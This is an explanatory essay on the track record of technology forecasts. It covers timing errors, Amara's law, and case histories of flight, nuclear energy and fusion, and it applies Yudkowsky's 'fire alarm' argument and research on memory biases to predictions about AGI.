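# Technological timelines: the historical record of optimists and pessimists, and the role of unpredictable breakthroughs

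## What optimists and pessimists about technology disagree on

Technology forecasting means predicting whether a new technology will arrive, when, and what difference it will make. Forecasters can't run experiments on the future, so they rely on the past, and arguments about flying cars or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) soon become arguments about history. Here, an optimist is someone who expects a technology earlier than it actually arrives, and a pessimist is someone who expects it later. Neither term implies that the technology is good or bad.

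Optimists and pessimists both tend to argue from historical examples. Optimists cite eminent people who dismissed something that later worked. *Profiles of the Future* (1962), by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, devotes a chapter to such cases, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible. Pessimists cite promised technologies that never arrived. *5 Fantastic Technologies That We Still Don't Have* (Winters, 2025), written for a society of mechanical engineers, lists fusion power, space settlements and flying cars. Similarly, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that most of the arguments he had seen about forecasts of ten years or more were purely anecdotal, with one side listing forecasts that look prescient and the other listing failures.

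The technology analyst Benedict Evans calls the two appeals "equal and opposite fallacies" in *Not even wrong*. People laughed at the aeroplane and the personal computer, but also at many things that deserved it. He compares the Wright brothers' first aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a backpack that could keep its wearer in the air for 21 seconds. Both looked like expensive toys. But the Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have taken nearly two tonnes of it, as anyone could have calculated in 1962. The aeroplane faced no such barrier. Evans argues that a forecaster needs a theory of why the technology will get better and why people will change their behaviour to use it, which an anecdote about someone else's mistake doesn't provide.

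The two appeals also concern different questions, so a reader can accept both. Newcomb was wrong about whether a machine could fly. Winters complains that cheap solar power on the ground removed much of the reason to pay for space settlements, which has no bearing on whether they are possible.

### Four claims about a technology

A sentence such as "fusion is thirty years away" can make any of four claims: that the technology is possible, that it will first work by some date, that it will be in wide use by some date, or that it will change the world in some particular way. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that people get their dates badly wrong because they jump between research, hype, large-scale deployment and the reshaping of an economy. He estimates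 that a research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then takes twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. He says the technologies that reshaped whole economies took over fifty years of deployment at scale. These are one experienced engineer's rules of thumb, but Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* describes similarly slow transitions in the past, with decades or centuries between the first practical invention and the end of the older technology.

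Claims that give a date can be scored by their signed timing error, which is the year the event happened minus the year forecast for it. If an event forecast for 1990 happened in 1987, the error is 1987 − 1990 = −3 years, and the forecaster was too pessimistic. A positive error means the forecaster was too optimistic. An average of signed errors can hide their size, because errors of −20 and +20 years average to zero.

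A forecast's score depends on what counts as the event. Suppose that in 1980 a forecaster had predicted self-driving cars for 2000. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich. Measured against that demonstration, the error is −13 years, so the forecast was much too pessimistic. In mid-2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, was licensed for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the other cars in the city. Measured against wide use, the error is at least +26 years and still growing, so the same forecast was much too optimistic.

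The meanings of terms also change. When Brooks published his dated predictions in January 2018, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could drive on a road and fly. Companies have since applied the term to electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels, and the head of one such company told him in March 2026 that it had sold six, at $4 million each. Many of Brooks's predictions also take the form "no earlier than", such as no earlier than 2036 for a flying car that any American with enough money can buy. Such a prediction can prove too pessimistic if the car arrives sooner, but no delay can show that it was too optimistic. A forecast of "never", the kind that optimists most enjoy quoting, gives no year to compare with the actual date, so its error can't be measured in years.

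Forecasters can misjudge what a technology will change as well as when it will arrive. Clarke, in a Caltech magazine around 1970, told the story of a British post office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer accepted that the telephone worked but saw it only as a replacement for the messengers he already had. Both supporters and opponents of railways expected trains to replace horses, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, yet the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905 because they were needed to carry loads to the station.

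Clarke's own forecasts in that article varied in accuracy. He wrote that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, a camera and a keyboard, on which people would read the newspapers and talk to anyone. This describes a home computer on the internet well, but his date was a couple of decades too early. He also predicted that many people would then be able to do most of their work from home, that this would solve the traffic problem, and that the city was doomed, though it would take a century to disappear. Odlyzko counters that people have been predicting for about two centuries that better communication will replace travel, while the two have grown together.

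In a similar, recent case from AI, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay in 2021 on what 2026 would look like. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, concede in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate". His predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he has acknowledged. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages (a capability, a product, early adoption, and the adaptation of institutions) and expect the last to be slow and hard to foresee even if capabilities advance quickly. Kokotajlo's essay is a single forecast, and people remember it because its technical predictions were so accurate.

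### Two popular generalisations

Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* (2014) was that educated opinion at any given time almost always massively underestimates what will be technically feasible. He thought futurists, meaning people who regularly speculated about future technology, judged feasibility far better as long as they respected known physics. But they often expected things too soon, and they had little skill at foreseeing social consequences or which working inventions would sell. If he is right, the optimist's anecdotes are mostly about educated people who underestimated what was feasible, while the pessimist's are mostly about futurists who expected it too soon.

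Muehlhauser called this an impression and wished that someone would fund a systematic survey. One of his readers pointed out that anyone who studies past predictions without a fixed rule for choosing them will tend to pick forecasters who were right or spectacularly wrong. For technologies whose feasibility was still unsettled, including AGI, Muehlhauser relied on the trend of opinion among intellectual elites, so he gave futurists some of their credit for cases that had not yet been decided.

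The better-known Amara's law comes from Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future in California, who said that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates this version to 1978. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965, with one year as the short run and five or ten as the long run, though his was about what people can get done rather than the effects of a technology.

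Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of the saying, gives a reason for each half. In the short run, technologists overlook friction. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of sending music over a network, but licensing law, record companies' incentives and means of payment were not ready for it. In the long run, they overlook how thousands of firms copying, adjusting and combining can add up to something like music streaming, which nobody designed at the outset. The explanation is plausible, but it is about adoption and consequences, so it gives no reason to think that engineers misjudge when a technology will first work.

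Amara's law is a saying, not a finding. It doesn't specify a sample of technologies, a measure of "effect" or how long the short and long runs are, so almost any history will fit it if one picks the dates afterwards. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the writer Matt Ridley does give lengths. He reckons that people expect too much of an innovation over ten years, too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. His examples are the internet, the human genome, electricity and steam locomotives, which all succeeded, and they leave out failures such as the Rocket Belt. A former colleague whom Ridley quotes says that Amara regarded the idea as an observation and was uncomfortable hearing it called his law.

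### Gradual, sudden and breakthrough

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether progress is gradual or sudden, and the answer depends first on what one measures. If the range of aircraft grows by ten per cent a year, a chart of range shows a smooth curve, but a chart of whether an aircraft can cross a particular ocean shows no change for years and then a jump. Measuring a whole economy instead of one industry makes sudden changes look more gradual. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (1994) that technology's fairly stable contribution to total growth masks paths within single sectors that are often highly discontinuous, with decades or even centuries of little change and then a new method that arrives without much warning.

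The time step matters as much. A quantity that grows by 40 per cent a year looks steady when measured annually, but multiplies about 29 times between measurements taken a decade apart. The economist Robin Hanson's post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, uses very long time steps. He holds that innovation is smooth at the largest scale because it comes in many small, fairly independent lumps, and he is sceptical of forecasts that rely on a big lump in any particular technology. But he finds four enormous jumps in the rate of growth itself, at the beginnings of natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years before industry and every fifteen years afterwards. Hanson counts that change as sudden because it took much less than one of the old doubling times, so a transition lasting several centuries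 would also count as sudden.

How sudden an advance seems may also depend on who is observing it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many famous advances follow lesser-known but still notable ones. An advance that surprises newspaper readers may look like one more of the same kind to specialists who followed the earlier steps.

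A breakthrough is an advance that opens a route to a goal that earlier methods were not reaching. It need not appear as a jump in performance, because the first version of a new technology, as AI Impacts also observes, almost always has very little practical value. A jump in performance can also happen without a new principle. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, argues from the history of wireless that the critical event is often the move of an existing technology into a new use, where different demands and more money improve it enough that it can displace its old competitors. On this account, the device changes slowly while the market changes fast, so a history of the device and a history of the market can both be accurate even though they describe different rates of change.

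### The attention argument

Some writers argue that most progress is gradual, so sudden breakthroughs get more attention than they deserve. Their argument assumes that people remember breakthroughs disproportionately and that most progress comes in small steps, but either could be true without the other.

Ridley argues in *How Innovation Works* that innovation is "nearly always a gradual, not a sudden thing", as Econlib reports. He says the public prefers stories about breakthroughs and the people who made them, and those people are tempted to forget their predecessors and rivals. The historian George Basalla, in *Continuity and Discontinuity* (2014), describes a widespread belief that lone geniuses such as Edison and the Wrights produced modern technology. Aeon's *Most of the time innovators don't move fast and break things* adds that almost all professional scientists and engineers of the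 past two centuries have worked on improving what already existed, though this does not establish how much of the total improvement came from that work.

*One process*, a post on the Progress Forum, ranks a set of improvements by size and finds no gap between the big ones and the small ones. The sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, with the second-largest improvement half as large as the largest, the third a third as large, and so on. If a hundred improvements followed that rule exactly, the largest would supply about 19 per cent of the total gain and the top ten about 56 per cent. The other ninety would be small and together supply less than half. "Most progress is gradual" would then be true only if it meant that most improvements are small, not that small improvements produce most of the gain.

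Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not apply to every forecast. A forecaster can probably ignore breakthroughs when estimating next year's battery price, but not when predicting the arrival of a technology that no present method can deliver. That technology depends on a breakthrough, however rare breakthroughs are.

Each kind of evidence bears on only part of the disagreement. Case histories can show that experts have called possible things impossible, and how a missing piece was found, but they cannot show how often this happens because, as Edgerton (2008) complains, we have histories of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. Scored collections of old forecasts can show the direction and size of timing errors, if the forecasts are specific enough to check. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which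 is either right or wrong, with a 1964 forecast that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988. Long records of cost and performance can show whether progress on a given measure is steady, but only for technologies that already work well enough to have a record. Searches for discontinuities, or jumps in a measured trend, can show how rare large jumps are, but the answer depends on the measure chosen. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore limits its conclusion that they are "rare" to "natural and desirable metrics". Past forecasts about AI and a unified physics come closest to the questions people most want answered, but many of the predicted events have not happened yet. For those forecasts, we know only a minimum timing error, which grows by a year every year.

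## Case histories: flight, nuclear energy and fusion

Flight and nuclear energy are the optimists' favourite examples, and fusion power is one of the pessimists' favourites. People often repeat the famous quotations from these cases without asking what the speaker knew at the time, or whether anyone else knew more.

### Flight

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, tested a glider at Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina. It flew a record 389 feet but produced much less lift than they had calculated. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's later account, in which he wrote that they considered the experiments a failure and that he had predicted men would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a Paris speech of November 1908, included in the collection *Aviation Quotations*, he recalled saying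 fifty years. Orville remembered a thousand. The brothers flew in 1903, so the signed timing error is −48 years (1903 − 1951) if Wilbur said fifty, and −998 if Orville was right.

Wilbur's pessimistic forecast had rested on a wrong constant. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, the brothers built a wind tunnel that autumn and tested 38 model wings in it. By mid-December, about four months after the forecast, they knew that the main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, a number in the formula for lift that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. The accepted value was about 50 percent too high, so the formula greatly overestimated the lift a wing could produce.

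On 7 October 1903 the piloted flying machine of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell straight into the Potomac when it was launched. Two days later the New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer accepted Langley's mathematics but doubted that any workshop could build such a machine accurately enough, and estimated from the time birds took to evolve that success might take "from one million to ten million years". The writer meant the figure as a joke but was scornful of the attempt, even though an unpiloted steam-driven model of Langley's had flown more than half a mile in 1896. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright noted in his diary that he and his brother had started assembling their aeroplane. It flew on 17 December, 69 days later.

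The longest of the Wrights' first powered flights, in December 1903, lasted 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* recounts that by October 1905 they could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, yet the press and public still hardly knew of them. According to *The Wrights*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, their secrecy frustrated imitators but also led people to doubt them, and the doubts ended only when Wilbur flew near Le Mans in 1908. Even enthusiasts could overlook their work. The engineer Lienhard found great excitement about flight in an aeronautical journal from January 1903, but the journal did not cover what the Wrights were doing.

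A few people anticipated the Wright brothers' success. Octave Chanute, an engineer who visited their camp in 1901, told them that their results were already better than anyone else's. According to Dayton History Books, Captain Ferdinand Ferber of the French army read a short article about their 1900 experiments in a German ballooning magazine, began writing to Chanute in 1901, and later wrote to the Wrights. Someone who knew about the wind-tunnel results had two years' warning of the first powered flight, which most newspaper readers learned about more than four years after it happened.

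### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Reports differ on exactly what he ruled out. In the Times version, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, he called splitting atoms a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. A 1939 biography has him adding that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use. Two days after the speech, a cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, *Marsh of Science* (1933), stated flatly that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford was correct about the means available in 1933,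 but the denial without a time limit was proved wrong a little over nine years later.

Rutherford had good reason for doubt. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the hits released. Backreaction therefore describes the remark as reasonable in context, but also reports an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford saw the possibility and played it down because he feared a weapon. In an earlier private letter, quoted by Badash and colleagues, Rutherford told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and that he slept soundly. This suggests that his doubt was sincere when he wrote the letter, but doesn't establish what he thought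 by 1933, after the discovery of the neutron.

Nuclear energy was a familiar idea by then. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy had described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel just before the First World War. But nobody knew how to make one nuclear reaction set off the next.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that the idea came to him as he crossed a London street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass could sustain a chain reaction, with one neutron leading to two, then four, then eight. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. The usual date for the idea is 12 September, though the BBC's *A Point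 of View* puts it in early October.

Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Parts of the scheme he applied to patent in 1934 relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. He was also little known among nuclear physicists, according to *Leo Szilard* on the US energy department's OSTI history site, and those he approached showed no enthusiasm. The version in the patent would not have worked, and his colleagues had sound reasons to doubt it, so the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article is generous in crediting him with a concept that worked the first time anyone tried it.

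By late 1938 Szilard had given up too. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, to withdraw it. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which uranium breaks into lighter elements when neutrons strike it. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly cancelled his withdrawal. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter with neutrons, had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it.

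Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's fear that fission might lead to a bomb. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When pressed, he called a chain reaction a remote possibility, which he then put at ten per cent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It) retells the exchange, which comes from Szilard's memory. Fermi was guessing, because no one had yet measured whether fission released enough neutrons. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon, and Fermi soon detected them in his own experiment. One success doesn't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since one in ten such possibilities should come true. The two men continued to differ, and *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) contrasts Szilard's belief that a bomb could be built with Fermi's view that it was unlikely.

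Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the United States tested and used atomic bombs in the summer of 1945. Before the discovery of fission, even the best-informed physicist had no particular reason to expect either. Afterwards, physicists who read the journals had almost four years' warning of the reactor and more than six of the bomb, but few used it. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought a weapon was a task for the next generation. Most other people first heard of such a weapon when they read about Hiroshima.

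Nuclear power's success then led to overly optimistic predictions. In 1955 the head of an American vacuum cleaner company predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* lists this prediction.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion heats the stars, and the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so physicists knew by then that the reaction worked. But a power plant has to keep its fuel at around a hundred million degrees for long enough to produce more energy than the whole plant consumes.

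In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In January 1958 British researchers at Harwell announced that their ZETA machine had probably done so. Cockcroft, by then the laboratory's director, said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons they had detected came from fusion in the hot gas. By May they had withdrawn the claim. The neutrons had come from nuclei that electric fields inside the machine had accelerated. Later machines also lost heat much faster than their designers expected.

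Some insiders were more cautious. Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, told a second Geneva conference in 1958 that economic fusion power might not be possible before the end of the century. Even that date proved too early, though his wording had allowed for a longer wait.

The size of Bhabha's error depends on what counts as control. JET, a European experiment in England, briefly produced more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, which would make the error +16 years. If the fuel has to release more energy than it receives, the error is +47 years, because the date is then 5 December 2022. On that day the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of hydrogen, and the fusion released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the shot, so the fusion energy was about one per cent of the electricity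 used.

The facility's staff had aimed to achieve ignition by 2012 and missed by ten years. People who followed the experiment had some warning, because a shot in August 2021 had produced fusion energy equal to about 70 per cent of the laser energy. But attempts to repeat it fell well short, so nobody could predict the date of ignition by extrapolating from the results.

In 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, so any forecast of a working power plant by 1975 is already off by at least 51 years. The builders of ITER, the large international reactor in France, plan to start using its full-power fuel in 2039, and it will not generate electricity even then. Private companies are more hopeful. Helion, for example, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

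### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future*, Arthur C. Clarke blamed mistaken denials that a technology was possible on two weaknesses, which he discussed in two chapters, both called "Hazards of Prophecy". The first chapter, which a website reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), covers failures of nerve, when forecasters have all the relevant facts but can't accept what follows from them. The second covers failures of imagination, when the decisive facts are still undiscovered and forecasters don't allow for them.

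Arthur C. Clarke's best examples of "failure of nerve" come from space travel. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. He concluded that reaching the moon was "basically impossible". But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because it can burn near the ground and pass its energy to a much smaller payload. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the moon would need a million tons of rocket for every pound carried. The real figure was roughly one ton. His mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

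William Pickering, another astronomer, made a similar mistake about aeroplanes. He calculated that, because the power needed rises with the cube of speed, an aeroplane that flew at 40 miles an hour on 30 horsepower would need about 470 horsepower to reach 100. By the same rule, 400 miles an hour would take 30,000 horsepower. Designers passed that speed in the 1930s with about a tenth of the power, because their aeroplanes had far less drag. In all three cases, the critic assumed that a calculation ruling out one design ruled out all of them.

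The astronomer Richard Woolley made a subtler mistake. In 1936 he reviewed a book on rockets whose author had reminded readers that people once thought flight impossible. Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". His point about method was fair, since the success of aeroplanes is weak evidence about rockets, but he was wrong about rockets themselves. He called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik was launched.

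Clarke's account fits flight and nuclear energy less well than he suggests. He says that the basic facts of aeronautics were all known when Simon Newcomb dismissed flight, yet the Wrights had to discover that a standard number in the lift formula was wrong. Newcomb was also denying that a practical machine could fly long distances, which a 59-second flight did not disprove. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his verdict and describes a 1911 journey that disproved it.

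Clarke attributes Rutherford's mistake to a failure of imagination, saying Rutherford did not consider that someone might discover a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. But Rutherford had joked in 1903 about a detonator that could set off a wave of disintegration through all matter, and his 1904 textbook described the enormous energy that would follow if anyone learned to control radioactive decay. He had imagined the possibility and thought it unlikely. Calling this a failure of imagination is easier in hindsight, because nobody in 1933 could know that the missing discovery was five years away.

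Clarke's argument is of little use for predicting dates, as fusion and flying cars show. His First Law holds that an elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. The fusion physicists of the 1950s were right that controlled fusion was possible, but the dates they predicted were decades off. Clarke also claims that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. No delay could refute this, because one can always reply that they didn't want it enough. The history of fusion gives that reply some support. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan with several levels of spending on fusion. The highest was projected to lead to a demonstration plant by 1990, and the lowest was projected never to lead to one. Actual spending later fell below the lowest level. But nobody tested whether the highest level would have worked, and the officials who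 drew up the plan had an interest in a larger budget.

Flying cars have worked for decades. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a small car with detachable wings, first flew in 1949 and won US government approval in 1956, but only about half a dozen were ever built. The World Economic Forum recalls that in 1966 Reader's Digest predicted flying cars by 1999. If that meant wide use, the prediction was at least 27 years too early. Flying cars needed no new physics, but a vehicle that meets the demands of both road and air tends to be a heavy aeroplane and a fragile car, and its owner also needs a pilot's licence and somewhere to take off. Clarke considered too much imagination "much rarer" than too little, but he discussed it mainly through visionaries such as Charles Babbage, who designed a computer a century before it was practical. His categories don't cover machines that work but that few people buy.

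### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, draws a different lesson from the same history: even people about to make an advance may not see it coming. His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He argues that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that people respond to an alarm because everyone hears it and nobody risks looking foolish. He expects that signs of approaching AGI will be like smoke, always open to dispute, and that people who wait for an alarm will wait too long.

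He claims that even leading scientists very often think an important technology is decades away when it is five years away. He gives several reasons. "Fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and a researcher can feel that way whether the answer is two years away or fifty. The date also depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. And researchers judge the difficulty by the tools they already have, as Rutherford did with his protons.

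Wilbur Wright, who went from despair to a solution in four months, is a good example of the first reason. Fermi is a weaker example. Yudkowsky describes him as 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, but in Szilard's account this was an offhand guess made weeks before the decisive measurement. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission would be fifty years off, but admits that he did not keep the citation. Both cases support his point about the best-informed people, because the Wrights and the Chicago team knew what was coming well before almost anyone else.

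Yudkowsky's examples all come from technologies that arrived sooner than expected. But researchers can also feel close to an answer when they are far away. In 1958 the Harwell team thought it had already achieved controlled fusion. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. His argument is a good reason to be uncertain in both directions, but not to expect an early date.

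Advance warning of a breakthrough also depends on whether people know what to measure. At the National Ignition Facility everyone agreed on the target, and anyone could see in 2021 that a shot had come close. Nuclear power had no comparable measure before 1938, because nobody knew which reaction to measure. For flying cars, the Aerocar's first flight was an obvious but misleading sign that wide use was near, since they are still not widely used 77 years later.

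Case histories therefore show that a confident denial can fail within months, but they don't show how often denials fail. Someone who predicted every January from 1804 to 1903 that nobody would fly a powered aeroplane that year would have been right 99 times and wrong once. Someone who predicted every January since 1955 that a fusion plant would supply the grid within twenty years would have been wrong 52 times by now, with the later forecasts still undecided. But those 52 failures would all come from one technology, so they would provide very little evidence about the next technology.

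## Why sudden breakthroughs are remembered better than slow improvement

The attention argument assumes that breakthroughs make up a larger share of people's picture of technological progress than of the progress itself. Suppose a technology improves by 5 per cent a year for 60 years and also doubles in performance overnight when someone invents a new method. The steady improvement multiplies performance by about 18.7 (1.05 to the power of 60), and the doubling brings the total to about 37.4. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the doubling supplies ln 2 ÷ ln 37.4, or about 19 per cent of the progress, equivalent to a little over 14 years of steady improvement. But only the doubling has a date and an inventor, so a short history of the technology would probably be mostly about it.

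The doubling's share of the total gain depends on the scale. In plain units of performance, the share is about 3 per cent if the doubling happens on the first day and about 51 per cent if it happens on the last. A logarithmic scale gives a doubling the same weight whenever it happens, which suits comparisons of rates of progress, but someone who cares about the extra tonnes of cargo might prefer plain units.

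### Memory and judgement

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

In one of their experiments, students listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, and 20 to less famous people of the other. Some of the students then wrote down the names they remembered. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 more famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 students judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

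Fame might have affected memory and judgement separately, so Lewandowsky and Smith made the obscure names easier to remember in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances* (1983). When 57 per cent of the names on a list were famous, students estimated 64 per cent. When the obscure names on a similar list appeared three times each, students recalled 28 per cent of them instead of 7 per cent, and their estimate of the famous share fell to 56 per cent, almost exactly right. The original error was only seven percentage points, but Tversky and Kahneman's students had to compare 19 names with 20, so even a slight bias could lead most of them to the wrong answer.

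Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2016 study with about 2,900 participants found the same bias. Many psychologists also reported that the feeling of ease itself sways people's judgement, apart from how many examples they recall, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias could account for all 200 of the significant results it examined, and the only registered replication did not support the effect. Memorable things seem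 more common than they are, but psychologists are less sure why.

Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a study that comes closer to the contrast between breakthroughs and slow improvement. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many. A fatal accident happens on a particular day and often gets into the newspapers, while most deaths from disease do not. Breakthroughs and small improvements differ in much the same way. None of these experiments was about technology, though, and people can remember the Wright brothers while knowing that later engineers did most of the work on aeroplanes. People probably overestimate what breakthroughs contributed, but the experiments don't show by how much.

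Hindsight, by contrast, makes past events seem more predictable than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Fischhoff told the others, often falsely, that one of the outcomes had occurred. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than the first group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked students in a second experiment to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points.

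Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the effect among 890 participants, with an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when all its comparisons were pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failure, from 2024, but both that study and the Brazilian one examined depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

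Hindsight matters in patent law because someone has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, found experimentally that hindsight distorted these decisions more than it distorted other legal judgements, even when the jury instructions warned against it. Tan (2022) suggests that people who know which approach worked find it hard to see why a sensible inventor might have preferred another.

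A forecaster with both biases would expect too many breakthroughs and be too confident in predicting their timing. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see no surprises in the past may face many in the future. Hindsight also makes past sceptics look more foolish than they were, which makes optimists' anecdotes more persuasive. But it may reduce the credit inventors get, since an advance that looks inevitable afterwards seems to have needed less insight.

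### What histories leave out

Histories of technology often date an invention to its first version, and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts gives several examples of how poorly first versions can perform. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon, whose builders had very little material and needed something usable quickly.

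A history that starts with a famous advance also leaves out its lesser-known predecessors. The laser dates from 1960, but engineers had intense electrical discharge lamps by the 1930s, and in the early 1940s the Manhattan Project made even brighter flashes by setting off explosives in argon. Progress in making brighter light had been fairly slow for more than a century before the 1930s, so it sped up before the laser was invented.

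Korzekwa thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of these patterns was mostly wrong. His cases came mainly from a search for sudden jumps, which favoured advances with a clear measure of performance. He also said that general acceleration might fully explain the predecessors, because on an accelerating curve every advance follows the fastest progress so far. A historian who can choose the measure afterwards can also find a predecessor for almost any advance.

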